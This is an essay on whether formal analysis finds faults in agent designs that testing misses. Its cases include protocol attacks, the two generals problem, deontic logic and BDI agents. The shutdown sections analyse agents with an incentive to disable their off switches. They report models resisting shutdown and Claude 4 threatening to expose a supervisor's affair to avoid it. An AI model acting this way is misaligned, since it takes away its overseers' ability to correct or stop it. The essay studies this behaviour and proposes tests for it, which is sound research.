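| The abnormality | The shot ends Fred's life | The wait unloads the gun |

Circumscription lets us conclude only what is true in all the minimal models. In one of them Fred is alive at the end, so we can't conclude that he is dead, only that he is alive or dead, which we knew already. The rule was supposed to let us ignore things nobody had reason to expect, but it failed on a story with three events.

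Hanks and McDermott found the same problem in Raymond Reiter's default logic and in a logic that McDermott had helped to invent. It also appeared when they represented time differently. This makes the result much stronger, because a defender couldn't simply blame the notation. ECSTER (1995), a bibliography on reasoning about space and time, describes the paper as celebrated and as a starting point for many later contributions. The longer version, *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection*, appeared in 1987.

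One way to repair the rule was to prefer models in which abnormalities happen as late as possible. Yoav Shoham developed a logic of this kind. The wait comes before the shot, so this preference rules out the model in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait. Hanks and McDermott thought the approach correctly described their simple example, but warned that it might be wrong in a richer one. If several years passed before the shot, it would be reasonable to assume that the gun was no longer loaded.

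A short story is enough to show a problem with a rule that prefers late abnormalities. *Temporal Projection and Explanation*, a 1989 paper, describes a "murder mystery" in which we don't know at the start if the gun is loaded. Someone fires it at Fred and then waits, and at the end Fred is dead. We would naturally conclude that the gun was loaded. But if it was empty, Fred must have died during the wait, which is a later abnormality than dying from the shot, so the rule leads us to conclude that the gun was empty.

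Programs that planned actions didn't necessarily have this problem. STRIPS, a planner from 1971, carried every fact forward unless the action's description listed it for deletion. A planner like that would treat a loaded gun as still loaded after waiting. Hanks and McDermott refuted the claim that a simple, general extension of logic could replace such special rules. They concluded that the preference for late abnormalities was the real theory, and that writing it as a circumscription axiom added little to our understanding.

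### A correct proof that missed an attack

In these examples, the people who found the faults knew what the right answer should be. Analysis is less reliable when nobody has thought of the case that would expose the fault, as happened with a security protocol that Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published in 1978.

The protocol lets two parties on a network make sure of each other's identity. It uses public keys, with which anyone can encrypt a message that only the owner of the key can read. Suppose the paper buyer wants to contact the office's bank. Once they have each other's keys, the protocol has three steps:

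1. The buyer picks a random number and sends it to the bank with its own name, encrypted for the bank.
2. The bank sends the number back with a random number of its own, encrypted for the buyer.
3. The buyer returns the bank's number, encrypted for the bank.

Only the bank could have read the first message, so the buyer concludes it is talking to the bank. The bank reasons the same way about its own number.

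In 1989 Michael Burrows, Martín Abadi and Needham published a logic for analysing protocols. It has operators for what each party believes, has received and once said, and for whether a message is fresh. They applied it to several protocols and found weaknesses. In the Needham-Schroeder protocol, for example, they noticed that nothing showed the public keys were up to date. But they also derived that the two parties end up with the right beliefs about their shared secret numbers.

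Gavin Lowe published an attack on the protocol in 1995. It requires a dishonest party with whom the victim has a legitimate reason to talk. Suppose the buyer contacts a crooked supplier:

1. The buyer picks the number 17 and sends it to the supplier with its name, encrypted for the supplier.
2. The supplier decrypts this message, encrypts it again for the bank and sends it on. The bank thinks that the buyer wants to talk.
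3. The bank picks the number 42 and replies with 17 and 42, encrypted for the buyer. The supplier can't read this reply, but passes it on.
4. The buyer recognises 17 and assumes that the supplier has answered. It sends 42 back, encrypted for the supplier.
5. The supplier reads 42 and sends it to the bank, which is now convinced that it is talking to the buyer.

The supplier may now be able to order a payment from the office's account. Real protocols use much longer numbers, but these don't prevent the attack, because the supplier never has to guess one. Lowe corrected the protocol by including the sender's name in the second message. The buyer would then find the bank's name in a reply that was supposed to come from the supplier, and would stop.

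Burrows, Abadi and Needham missed the attack in their 1989 analysis because they assumed that the participants were honest. They said they weren't trying to deal with untrustworthy ones. They also assumed that the buyer's number and the bank's number were secrets between the buyer and the bank. Their derivation was correct, but the attack violates these assumptions, because the buyer picks 17 to share with the supplier and later gives the supplier the bank's 42 as well.

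Lowe then reproduced the attack by running a model checker on a small system with one party that starts a conversation, one that responds, and an intruder who can intercept messages and also take part as an ordinary user. The checker found no attack on the corrected protocol. Lowe also proved by hand that if the corrected protocol had an attack in a larger system, it would have one in the small system too.

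The belief logic missed a fault that another kind of formal analysis could find, mainly because Lowe's intruder could be a legitimate user. Running the protocol for years might not have revealed the fault, because the attack looks normal to the buyer and the bank. Needham and Schroeder warned in 1978 that protocols like theirs were prone to subtle errors that people were unlikely to notice in normal operation.

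### An off switch and its hidden assumption

A recent example comes from research on agents that people can safely turn off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell suggested building agents that want what a person wants but are uncertain what that is, which gives them a reason to leave their off switches alone.

Suppose the paper buyer estimates that an unusual order is equally likely to be worth 100 euros to the office manager or to cost her 60. If it places the order without asking, the average result is (100 − 60)/2 = 20 euros. If it lets her stop the order, she allows a good one and stops a bad one, so the average is (100 + 0)/2 = 50 euros. The program therefore does better by asking. The general result requires the manager to decide rationally and to know what the order is worth to her. The 2017 paper also showed that the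 incentive to ask gets weaker if she makes mistakes.

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2025), Andrew Garber and colleagues, again including Russell, dropped the assumption that the person knows everything the agent knows. They proved that an agent may then avoid being switched off even if it shares the goals of a perfectly rational person. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. The program knows if the price of paper is about to jump, and only the manager knows if the storeroom is full. All four combinations are equally likely, and the order has these values in euros:

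| | Storeroom empty | Storeroom full |
|---|---|---|
| Price about to jump | +100 | +20 |
| Price stable | +10 | −60 |

If the program always asks, the manager has to decide without knowing the price. With an empty storeroom, the order is worth 55 euros on average, so she allows it. With a full storeroom, it loses 20 euros on average, so she stops it. Over all four cases, the average result is (100 + 10 + 0 + 0)/4 = 27.5 euros.

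Now suppose the program orders without asking when the price is about to jump and asks when the price is stable. If the manager knows this, she can infer from the question that the price is stable, so she allows the order only if the storeroom is empty. The average rises to (100 + 20 + 10 + 0)/4 = 32.5 euros. No other policy does as well, so an ideal program would order without asking her in half the cases.

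The manager might be happy with this, since she gains 5 euros on average. But people mainly want an off switch in case they gave the program the wrong goal, and in half of the cases this program acts without giving her a chance to stop it. If the program could tell her the price, she would have all the information and asking her would cost nothing. However, Garber and colleagues found that allowing an agent to send only limited messages can make it defer to people less often.

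They found this without building an agent to the 2017 design. As with Needham and Schroeder's protocol, the original proof was correct but depended heavily on an assumption about what people know. The new result shows that the incentive can disappear, but not how often this would happen with real agents or how large the effect would be.

### How often would the faults have mattered?

The value of finding a fault on paper depends on whether tests would have revealed it anyway and whether it would have done any harm. Lowe's attack could have been very harmful, yet ordinary use would probably not have revealed it. The theorem about Kohl was plainly wrong, but it is hard to imagine a program in which it would cause trouble, because programmers can't make a goal come true by assuming that it will.

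Some evidence suggests that developers could work around the faults in Cohen and Levesque's theory. Creel and colleagues report that the theory helped motivate Nicholas Jennings's industrial robotics application and Milind Tambe's STEAM, a system for teams of agents. Both came after Singh's critique but at least ten years before Creel and colleagues repaired the theory. The developers may have used only the parts of the theory that worked, or fixed the rest while programming without reporting the fixes.

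We can't judge from famous cases how common each situation is. People publish an analysis when they find a fault, but rarely report that they spent a month on a theory and found none. They also seldom implement the faulty version to see what would have happened.

A better test would be to give two groups the same set of, say, thirty new agent proposals. One would analyse them on paper and the other would build and test them, and neither would see the other's results until the end. Some testers would have to play dishonest users, or the group would miss attacks like Lowe's. Independent judges would then decide which faults were serious, without knowing who had found them.

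Suppose the analysts found 12 serious faults and the testers found 10, with 4 on both lists. Analysis would then have found 8 faults that testing missed. We could also estimate how many faults both groups missed. The testers found a third of the faults on the analysts' list. If they also found a third of all the faults, there would be about 30 in total. The two groups found 18 different faults between them, so about 12 would remain. This estimate assumes that faults that are easier to find by analysis aren't also easier to find by testing. If they are, more than 12 faults probably remain.

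If the testers caught 11 of the analysts' 12 faults instead, analysis would mostly find the same faults sooner, and its value would depend on the resources that analysis and implementation require. The researchers would also have to keep the faulty programs running for a while, preferably in a simulation, to find out how much damage the faults did.

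## Can analysis reveal new problems and missing concepts?

The previous section described faults in particular theories and designs that more care might have prevented. Analysis can also uncover problems that no author could avoid, and give designers concepts they lacked.

### Two generals and one messenger

In 1978 the database researcher Jim Gray described a problem about two generals, now known as the coordinated attack problem. Their divisions are camped on two hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. If both divisions attack at the same time, they win, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals have no plan in advance, and neither will attack without being sure that the other will too. They can communicate only by a messenger, who takes an hour for each trip and may get lost or be captured. On this night every trip goes well. How long will it take the generals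 to arrange an attack?

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) explains why two generals can never coordinate an attack if their messages might not arrive. General A sends the message "attack at dawn", and General B receives it. A doesn't know that B received it, and B wouldn't attack without it, so A waits for a reply. B replies but doesn't know whether the reply arrived, and knows that A won't attack without it, so B waits for a reply to the reply, and so on.

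The story suggests that more messages won't help, and a short proof shows that they can't:

1. Suppose some procedure guarantees a joint attack. Take the smallest number of delivered messages that is enough for one, and call it *n*.
2. *n* can't be zero, because the generals have no plan without a message.
3. The general who sends the last message attacks without learning whether it arrived, so he would also attack if it got lost.
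4. The procedure guarantees that the generals attack together, so the other general must attack even if the last message never reaches him.
5. So *n* − 1 delivered messages are enough, which contradicts the first step.

The generals lack common knowledge. A group has common knowledge of a fact if everyone in it knows the fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. B learns the plan when the first message arrives, and A learns that B knows it when the reply arrives. Each delivery adds at most one level of knowledge, so no finite number of deliveries can produce common knowledge.

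A puzzle about muddy children shows that the higher levels can matter. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father says that at least one of them is muddy, which both already knew, and asks if either can tell whether they are muddy themselves. Both say no. Alice then reasons that if she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and concluded that he was the muddy one, so she must be muddy too. She couldn't have concluded this before her father spoke, because she didn't know that Bob knew there was any mud.

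Halpern and Moses prove that under any correct procedure, generals who attack have common knowledge that they are attacking. They also prove that when messages can always get lost, nothing becomes common knowledge unless it would have done so without any messages. Without messages the generals stay in their camps, so under any correct procedure they never attack.

Guaranteed delivery doesn't solve the problem if the timing is uncertain. Suppose every message arrives either at once or after exactly one second, and a program sends a message without a timestamp at noon. One second later, the sender knows that the message has arrived. But the receiver can't tell how long the message took, so it has to wait one second after receiving it to be sure that the sender knows. The sender has to allow for this in turn. Each further round of "the sender knows that the receiver knows" takes another second,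 so they never reach common knowledge. If both programs can read the same clock and the message includes its sending time, they have common knowledge at one second past noon.

### What designers can have instead

Because real clocks never agree perfectly, Halpern and Moses conclude that, strictly speaking, practical systems can't attain new common knowledge. Even people in the same room can't, because they don't all take in an announcement at exactly the same instant. Yet people and computers coordinate all the time. Halpern and Moses resolve this apparent paradox by pointing out that only perfectly simultaneous action requires common knowledge, and few tasks require perfect simultaneity.

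One substitute is to make coordination very likely. Suppose two offices want their purchasing programs to share a pallet of paper, and an office whose program orders alone will have more paper than it can store. One message in ten gets lost. The first program sends its message three times and then orders, and the second orders if it receives at least one copy. The first program orders alone only if all three copies get lost, which has a probability of one in a thousand (0.1<sup>3</sup>) if losses are independent. They may not be, since a network outage could lose all three copies together.

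When messages always arrive within a known time limit, designers can aim for everyone to act within a short interval. Halpern and Moses define a corresponding state, ε-common knowledge, by replacing "everyone knows" with "everyone comes to know within an interval of length ε". Databases with copies at several sites work roughly like this. The sites record a transaction at slightly different moments, so their records briefly disagree. If messages are sure to arrive but nobody knows when, designers can still aim for everyone to act eventually. If messages may get lost, even that can't be guaranteed.

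Gray described the problem in 1978, before Halpern and Moses analyzed it using the logic of knowledge, and Yemini and Cohen soon proved that it has no solution, without using any notion of knowledge. As *Common knowledge revisited* recounts, Halpern and Moses used the link with common knowledge to give a new proof. Their analysis also showed that uncertain timing causes the same trouble as lost messages, and it gave designers a way to work out which weaker guarantee a task needs. Experiments alone would have been a poor way to learn that no procedure works, because engineers could have found a rare failure in each of a thousand procedures without learning that the next one would fail as well.

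### An agent that does not mind being switched off

Unlike the generals' problem, which came from engineering practice, the shutdown problem came from people thinking about machines that did not exist yet. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with attempts to correct it. Among other things, it should let its programmers switch it off, avoid deceiving them, repair broken safety measures, and make sure that any new agents it builds can be switched off too. They looked for a goal that would make an agent behave this way toward a single shutdown button.

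In a hypothetical example, an agent expects to achieve 10 units of its goal if it keeps running and 5 if someone shuts it down. The probability that someone will press the shutdown button is 0.2, and disabling the button would lose the agent 0.5 units. It expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9 units if it leaves the button alone and 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 if it disables it. So it disables the button, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

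We could try changing what a shutdown is worth to the agent. The table also includes the option of pressing the button itself, again at a cost of 0.5:

| What the agent does | Shutdown worth 5 | Shutdown worth 10 | Shutdown worth 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the button alone | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Disables the button | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Presses the button | 4.5 | 9.5 | 14.5 |

If shutdown is worth too much, the agent wants someone to shut it down. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent that can't reach its own button might do something harmful to get its programmers to press it. They prove both results in general. With our numbers, the agent leaves the button alone if shutdown is worth between 7.5 and about 10.6. If interfering lowered the agent's utility by only 0.05, the safe range would shrink to between 9.75 and about 10.06. The better an agent is at interfering, the more precisely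 its programmers have to set the value.

A fixed value won't stay right for long either, since the agent's prospects change. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, suggested making the agent indifferent. He imagined a person ready to blow up an AI if it turned against people, and the AI not caring whether the explosives went off. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, if someone shuts the agent down, it receives exactly what it would have expected to get if nobody had pressed the button, so the compensation changes with its prospects. In our example shutdown then counts as 10, as in the middle column, and the agent no longer has a motive to disable the button.

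Now suppose the button is broken and the agent could repair it by giving up 0.1 utility. The agent gets 10 if it does nothing and 9.9 if it repairs the button, whether or not anyone presses it later, so it leaves the button broken. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent won't give up any utility to preserve its shutdown behaviour, however bad the consequences of losing it. In their example, an agent that writes software for heavy machinery on a building site won't program the machines to stop when someone presses the button if that takes any extra effort.

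The compensation also gives the agent a reason to gamble. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5 if it just watches. If it instead builds an arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The agent's compensation for a shutdown is then 10, so it expects 10 whichever way the coin lands.

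Someone who built the compensated agent and tested only whether it disabled its button would have counted it as a success. A simple simulation could have revealed both new problems, but only if someone had thought to break the button or add the coin. Soares and colleagues thought of such cases by working through the definition. They also arrived at the question of how much of its resources an agent should devote to keeping its shutdown button working, which no experiment can answer by itself. "Whatever it takes" is a bad answer because the agent might then use up its resources checking the button repeatedly.

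### Theorems about shutdown and their assumptions

In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a more general result, which *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) restates and criticises. Thornley's agent can make a press of the button more or less likely, or leave the button alone. Our example assumed that the agent gives every outcome a number, but Thornley's result doesn't. It relies on six assumptions, most of which are familiar principles of consistent choice. For instance, the agent's preferences aren't circular, and it plans by first working out what it would do later. The sixth is that the agent cares only about what happens as a result of interfering with the button, not about whether it has interfered.

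Under the six assumptions, an agent that prefers the outcome it expects if the button is not pressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to cause one. To avoid both behaviors, a designer has to either create an agent with no preference between the two outcomes or give up one of the assumptions.

Thorstad accepts the proof but thinks the theorem leaves out what happens when someone asks the agent to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat the disgusting things it finds on walks but drops them when told to. An agent that cares about people's welfare should take an urgent request to shut down as a sign that carrying on could be disastrous, and may then prefer to stop. If it cares about respecting people's wishes, it won't be indifferent to having interfered with the button after such a request, so the sixth assumption fails.

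Soares and colleagues had considered a similar idea and found it insufficient. They imagine an agent that is uncertain about its exact goal and whose programmers told it to maximise people's inner satisfaction. The programmers expect to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The agent would use their reactions to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better on people, and would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off. So a request to stop helps only if the programmers have already got the agent to care about the right thing. In reply to a related argument by Thornley, Thorstad says that an agent can fall well short of doing everything we want without being so indifferent to us that it would ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe. Neither side can settle by proof how far real agents fall short of doing what we want.

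Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried in 2023 to connect the theory to training. As Thorstad describes their model, an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that would have led to the best behaviour in training. It then meets a situation unlike any it was trained on, where it can shut down or move to other states. A goal that favours shutdown can be turned into a new goal by swapping the value of being shut down with the value of a state to which the agent can keep returning. If the agent cares enough about the future, the new goal favours staying on, and it fits the training equally well. The more such states there are, the less likely the agent is to choose shutdown.

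Thorstad objects that training does affect behaviour in new situations. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one. He seems right that "equally likely" is a poor description of current models. The derivation is still useful because it shows that the conclusion comes from an assumption researchers can test.

The theorems have also led to a design. Carissa Cullen and colleagues, building on Thornley's work, trained agents in small grid worlds to have no preference between shorter and longer lives. Thorstad reports that the agents collected nearly as many coins as possible for whatever length of life they had, and chose almost at random between lengths. He thinks choosing at random reduces performance too much. If a short life offered one coin and a long life nine, an ordinary agent would choose the long life,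 while an agent that chose at random would average five coins.

### Shutdown tests on language models

By 2025, researchers could test some of this on language models. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models maths problems. The models had to run a command to receive each new problem. Partway through, they were told that the next use of the command would start a script to shut them down. Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still answered later problems.

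The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown requests reduced the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of runs when told that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, and in 2 per cent when told that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

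A program might behave this way because it calculates, as in our example, that it will get more done if it keeps running. But a model that received two conflicting instructions and followed the first would behave the same way. So might a model that had learned in training to get past anything that interrupts a task, without calculating how a shutdown would affect its results.

Later results make confusion a plausible explanation for much of the behaviour. According to Thorstad, Google DeepMind researchers expanded the stronger instructions to explain how to let the shutdown happen, and three leading models stopped resisting completely. They also stopped when the researchers told them that they had to shut down because a more capable system would replace them. A model that valued its own survival should have resisted more after hearing this. A model that only wanted the problems solved might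 not mind if it assumed that its replacement would solve them, so this result doesn't rule out the calculation.

In an Anthropic experiment, Claude 4 read invented emails implying that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. This threat is harder to explain as confusion about which instruction to follow. But the model may have been continuing a familiar kind of story, since the emails gave it both the danger of a shutdown and a way to prevent it.

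These experiments show that models sometimes act as the theory would lead us to expect, but not that the models do so for the reason in the theory. The 2015 analysis suggests a better test. Researchers could keep the wording of the shutdown notice fixed and vary how many problems are left. If resistance is as common with one problem left as with fifty, the model probably isn't weighing the answers it would lose. Researchers could also promise full marks for every unanswered problem, which is the compensation from our example. If the model resists because it wants the marks, and it believes the promise, it should stop resisting.

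### An overdraft that broke a database

Soares and colleagues started with a concept and found that nobody could make it precise, whereas Frank Dignum started with a practical database problem and found the concept for it in deontic logic. Dignum and Sonenberg illustrate the problem with a bank. A customer may overdraw an account by at most $100 and has to pay monthly interest on the overdraft. If the balance is −$100 and the bank charges $2 in interest, the balance falls to −$102. The bank can refuse a withdrawal that would break the limit, but it can't force the customer to pay money in.

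The databases of the time treated such rules as statements that had to be true together with the data. In classical logic, a single contradiction makes it possible to derive anything:

1. By the rule, the balance is not below −$100.
2. So either the balance is not below −$100 or the customer owns the bank.
3. By the data, the balance is below −$100.
4. So the customer owns the bank.

A database from which anything follows is useless, so the system would halt.

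Deontic logic avoids this by separating what is the case from what ought to be. In the standard form of the logic, a statement is obligatory if it is true in every ideal world, and the real world needn't be ideal. "The balance ought not to be below −$100" and "the balance is −$102" can therefore both be true. The database can then record the violation and include a rule for getting back to normal, such as asking the customer for the $2. Dignum says he could implement this with standard means.

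The logic could represent that something was wrong, but he soon needed it to show what had caused the violation and to distinguish a customer who had broken one rule once from a customer who had broken several rules or the same one repeatedly. He suggests that the logic would need a separate non-ideal state for each case.

### Chisholm's paradox

A deeper problem concerns the repair rule itself. In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a man who ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming, and if he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them. He doesn't go. We understand this perfectly well, but standard deontic logic can't represent it properly. The bank has the same problem if it sends warning letters:

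1. The customer ought to stay within the limit.
2. It ought to be that if the customer stays within the limit, the bank sends no warning.
3. If the customer exceeds the limit, the bank ought to send a warning.
4. The customer has exceeded the limit.

The first line means that the customer stays within the limit in every ideal world. By the second, the bank sends no warning in any ideal world, so it ought not to send one. But the third and fourth lines imply that it ought to send one. The standard logic doesn't allow this conflict because it requires at least one ideal world, and the bank can't both send and not send a warning there. The rule meant to repair the database has therefore made it inconsistent again.

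Rewriting the lines doesn't help much. We could change the second to "if the customer stays within the limit, the bank ought not to send a warning". But in classical logic, a conditional is true whenever its first half is false. Since the customer has exceeded the limit, the new line is true, and so is "if the customer stays within the limit, the bank ought to send flowers". We could instead change the third line to "it ought to be that if the customer exceeds the limit, the bank sends a warning". This follows from the first line alone, because nobody exceeds the limit in an ideal world. The same sentence with "flowers" in place of "a warning" follows for the same reason.

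One solution, which goes back to work by Bengt Hansson in 1969, is to rank worlds instead of dividing them into ideal ones and the rest:

| Rank | Customer within the limit | Bank sends a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | yes | no |
| 2 | yes | yes |
| 3 | no | yes |
| 4 (worst) | no | no |

Something ought to happen under a condition if it happens in the best worlds that meet the condition. The bank ought not to send a warning when no condition is given, but it ought to send one given that the customer has exceeded the limit, so the two obligations no longer conflict. A program still has to determine which obligation applies today, so someone has to add a rule about which facts nobody can now change.

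A programmer could write "if the balance is below −$100, send a warning" without noticing the paradox, so it is partly a problem of notation, like logical omniscience. But any agent that has to follow rules must distinguish what would be best from what is best now that something has gone wrong. A program that derived its duties from a world where everyone obeyed would never prepare a warning. Dignum says that studying such difficulties didn't directly solve problems in his later work, but made him alert to where they would appear, for example in procedures whose designers can't foresee every situation.

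### Desires, goals and trade documents

Dignum and Sonenberg give another example of a concept they arrived at without writing a program. In 2002, they and David Kinny argued that agents in open systems, where different people's programs interact, should represent desires and goals separately. Many designs treated the two as the same, but an agent's goals can depend on its promises and the norms of its group as well as on its desires.

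Suppose the office's paper-buying program has promised a supplier to take twenty boxes every month, but this month it would rather buy from someone cheaper. If the program stores only desires, the programmer has to enter the promise as another desire, which a large enough discount could outweigh. If it stores goals separately, the promise can create a goal of ordering twenty boxes even though the program has no desire to do so. The program can also correctly give the promise as its reason for ordering, which may matter to a supplier deciding whether to trust it.

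They present this as a case where conceptual analysis was useful by itself, but describe the results as tentative first steps towards guidelines. They don't report a system that worked better because of the distinction, so in 2002 it was still a proposal.

Their example from electronic trade is better. Traders had long used paper documents in a fixed order, and auditors had rules for checking these procedures. When trade moved to computers, designers had to decide which steps to keep. Dignum and his colleagues analysed the auditors' rules using a logic with operators for knowledge. They found that one purpose of the rules was to give both parties equal knowledge of how far the transaction had got, in a form that neither could later deny. Designers could then ask whether an electronic message served that purpose as well as a signed document, instead of reproducing every paper document.

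### Did anyone need a new logic?

Edmonds objects that predicate logic could already express all of this, and Dignum concedes the point for his own case. A database table called "violations", with columns for the customer, the rule and the date, would even record the causes and repetitions that his deontic logic left out. Some programmers probably built such tables without having heard of deontic logic.

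Sonenberg answers that knowing that predicate logic is expressive enough doesn't help anyone find a compact and natural way to represent a particular problem. This reply is fair but limited. Before someone can add a table of violations, they have to think of a broken rule as an ordinary event to record, instead of an error that should never occur. Dignum got this idea from deontic logic, but someone else could have learned it from a lawyer without using deontic logic.

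Common knowledge is a stronger case because people derived results from it. Yemini and Cohen wrote their proofs without the concept, but they complained that such proofs were cumbersome and that better tools would make them shorter and more convincing. Halpern and Moses used the concept to derive results about every message system of a certain kind, including some in which no message is ever lost. That seems to meet Edmonds's own requirement of inferential power, even though a logician could, with enough effort, translate every line into predicate logic.

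### Norms and incentives for language-model agents

Dignum now thinks that the builders of language-model agents have left out many concepts from his field. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2025) compares ten of these concepts with current practice. It rates norms and institutions as "not modeled", negotiation as absent, and mechanism design as rarely applied. Mechanism design means choosing the rules of an interaction so that self-interested agents produce a good overall result. For example, trucks could bid for each package based on their delivery costs, and the truck with the lowest cost would get the job.

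Dignum and Dignum think a norm matters most when people decide to break it. Drivers normally obey the speed limit, but everyone accepts that a man may speed to get his partner to hospital when she is about to give birth. A list of fixed constraints can't represent such exceptions. Dignum and Dignum also doubt that language models can learn them from text, because violations are rare and varied.

They offer examples for these claims but no experiment. Their rating for norms is about explicit models, and an agent without one may still follow norms. Language models were trained on many stories about people who broke a rule for a good reason, and can probably explain why the speeding driver deserves sympathy. Researchers would still have to test whether an agent with a budget and a deadline would act sensibly on this.

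There is at least a small test for incentives. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, point out that the new standards for messages between agents do nothing to ensure a fair or efficient deal. They had three language-model agents bid in an auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The agents valued the item at, for example, 40, 65 and 90. No bidder can do better than to bid its true value, because its bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays.

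Albayaydh and Zhao ran the auction thirty times with each of two models from Meta's Llama family. The agent with the highest value won every time. With the larger model, the winner always bid its true value of 90. With the smaller one, the winner bid its true value only once, and its bids ranged from 75 to 100. They conclude that a rule that makes honesty the best policy doesn't guarantee honest agents, and that someone who checked only who won would have missed the difference between the models.

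However, the mistakes did not reduce the smaller model's payoff. If the second-highest bid is 65, every bid from 75 to 100 wins at the same price. If a rival had bid 85, a bid of 75 would have lost an item worth 90, and if a rival had bid 95, a bid of 100 would have won the item for more than it was worth. The experiment would be more informative if rivals made bids this close to the item's value.

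In another task, two agents divided two goods that they valued differently. An even split would achieve 75 per cent of the best possible total. When the agents bargained freely and reached a deal, they averaged 75 per cent with the smaller model and 76 per cent with the larger. With a fixed format for offers and a program that checked each message, the averages rose to 78 and 83 per cent. The smaller model's gain could be due to chance, but the larger model's probably isn't. A third task, on dividing up work fairly, failed in 23 of 24 runs, and the researchers found a flaw in how they had set it up.

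This was a rough study of two fairly small models, and it didn't test norms. The overdraft would make a good first test of them. Researchers could give an agent a limit that a compulsory charge is about to break, and see whether it stops working, ignores the limit, or reports the violation and asks the customer for the two dollars. All the agents could have the rule in plain English, which can express a norm at least as well as predicate logic can, and half could also have an explicit record of violations and repairs. If both groups did equally well, builders would have little reason to add the record.

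## Did theories that came first lead to working systems?

Frank Dignum's main historical argument is that logics with obvious faults still led to programs. In their reply to Edmonds, Dignum and Sonenberg describe dMARS, an agent system from the early 1990s, as the first attempt to implement the BDI logic. They add that a later logic, KARO, led to the programming language 3APL, and that the language ConGolog also came out of formal work. The dates support them on ConGolog and partly on KARO, but not on dMARS.

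### Intentions on a robot

In his 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Michael Bratman argued that people need intentions partly because they have little time to think. Someone who has decided to catch the nine o'clock train doesn't compare it with every other train while walking to the station. The decision rules out a meeting at half past nine, but details such as where to sit can be settled later.

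The same year, *Reactive Reasoning and Planning* (Georgeff and Lansky, 1987) described the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which controlled a robot called Flakey at SRI International in California. Georgeff and Lansky imagined Flakey as an astronaut's assistant on a space station. If an astronaut asked for a wrench, the robot would plan a route and set off. If on the way it noticed a warning light for one of the station's jets, it would deal with the jet and then resume fetching the wrench. Flakey carried out much of this in tests.

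PRS has a database of facts, a set of goals, a library of procedures, and a stack of the procedures it is carrying out. Georgeff and Lansky write that we can view the database as the system's beliefs and the stack as its intentions. The procedures consist of subgoals, not individual movements, so the robot can set off with a rough plan and work out the details on the way.

The design in the 1987 paper is close to Bratman's view of plans, but the paper justifies it by the faults of existing planning programs, which worked out a whole course of action before moving, however urgent the situation was. Bratman taught at Stanford, and the paper lists a Stanford research centre as one of its affiliations, so he and the programmers may have exchanged ideas before either side published. Georgeff later said Bratman's philosophy inspired this kind of design. Still, Bratman's book and the robot date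 from the same year, so they are poor evidence that a finished theory produced a program.

The philosophy is more clearly linked to a program that Bratman himself helped design. In 1988 he, David Israel and Martha Pollack described an agent with a filter that discards options incompatible with its existing plans, unless those options are important enough to override the filter. *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990) presents a simulated world that Pollack and Marc Ringuette built to test such agents. In it, a robot moves around a grid and earns points by pushing tiles into holes that appear and vanish. The experimenter can change how the robot reasons and how the world behaves. Pollack and Ringuette hypothesized that the best way for an agent to manage its own reasoning depends largely on its environment.

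### Bold and cautious agents

In 1991 David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simplified Tileworld to test how often an agent should reconsider its plans. Their agents ran on PRS and scored points by reaching holes before the holes vanished. A bold agent finished its current plan before making a new one, while a cautious agent planned again after every step. Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed and how long planning took. They measured an agent's effectiveness as the points it scored divided by the points it could have scored.

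When planning took time and the world changed slowly, the bold agents did better. The cautious ones spent much of their time confirming that their plans were still good. When the world changed quickly, the cautious agents did better, because the bold ones kept walking towards holes that had already vanished.

A small example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a hole is eight steps away, each step takes one unit of time, and making a plan takes two:

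| | Bold agent | Cautious agent |
|---|---|---|
| The hole stays | reaches it after 2 + 8 = 10 units | reaches it after 8 × (2 + 1) = 24 units |
| The hole vanishes after 5 units | walks on until 10 | notices after 6, when it next plans |

Caution adds 14 units of time if the hole stays and saves 4 if it vanishes. In this example, it saves time on average only if the hole vanishes in more than 14 of 18 cases. If planning took no time, both agents would reach the hole in 8 units, so caution would add no time.

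Kinny and Georgeff also tried agents that kept to their plans but reacted to certain events, such as when the hole they were heading for disappeared. These did better than blindly bold agents. In the example, such an agent would give up after 5 units, without any extra planning time. The Tileworld researchers later repeated and extended these experiments in an improved version of the test bed. They too found that the value of sticking to a plan depended strongly on the environment.

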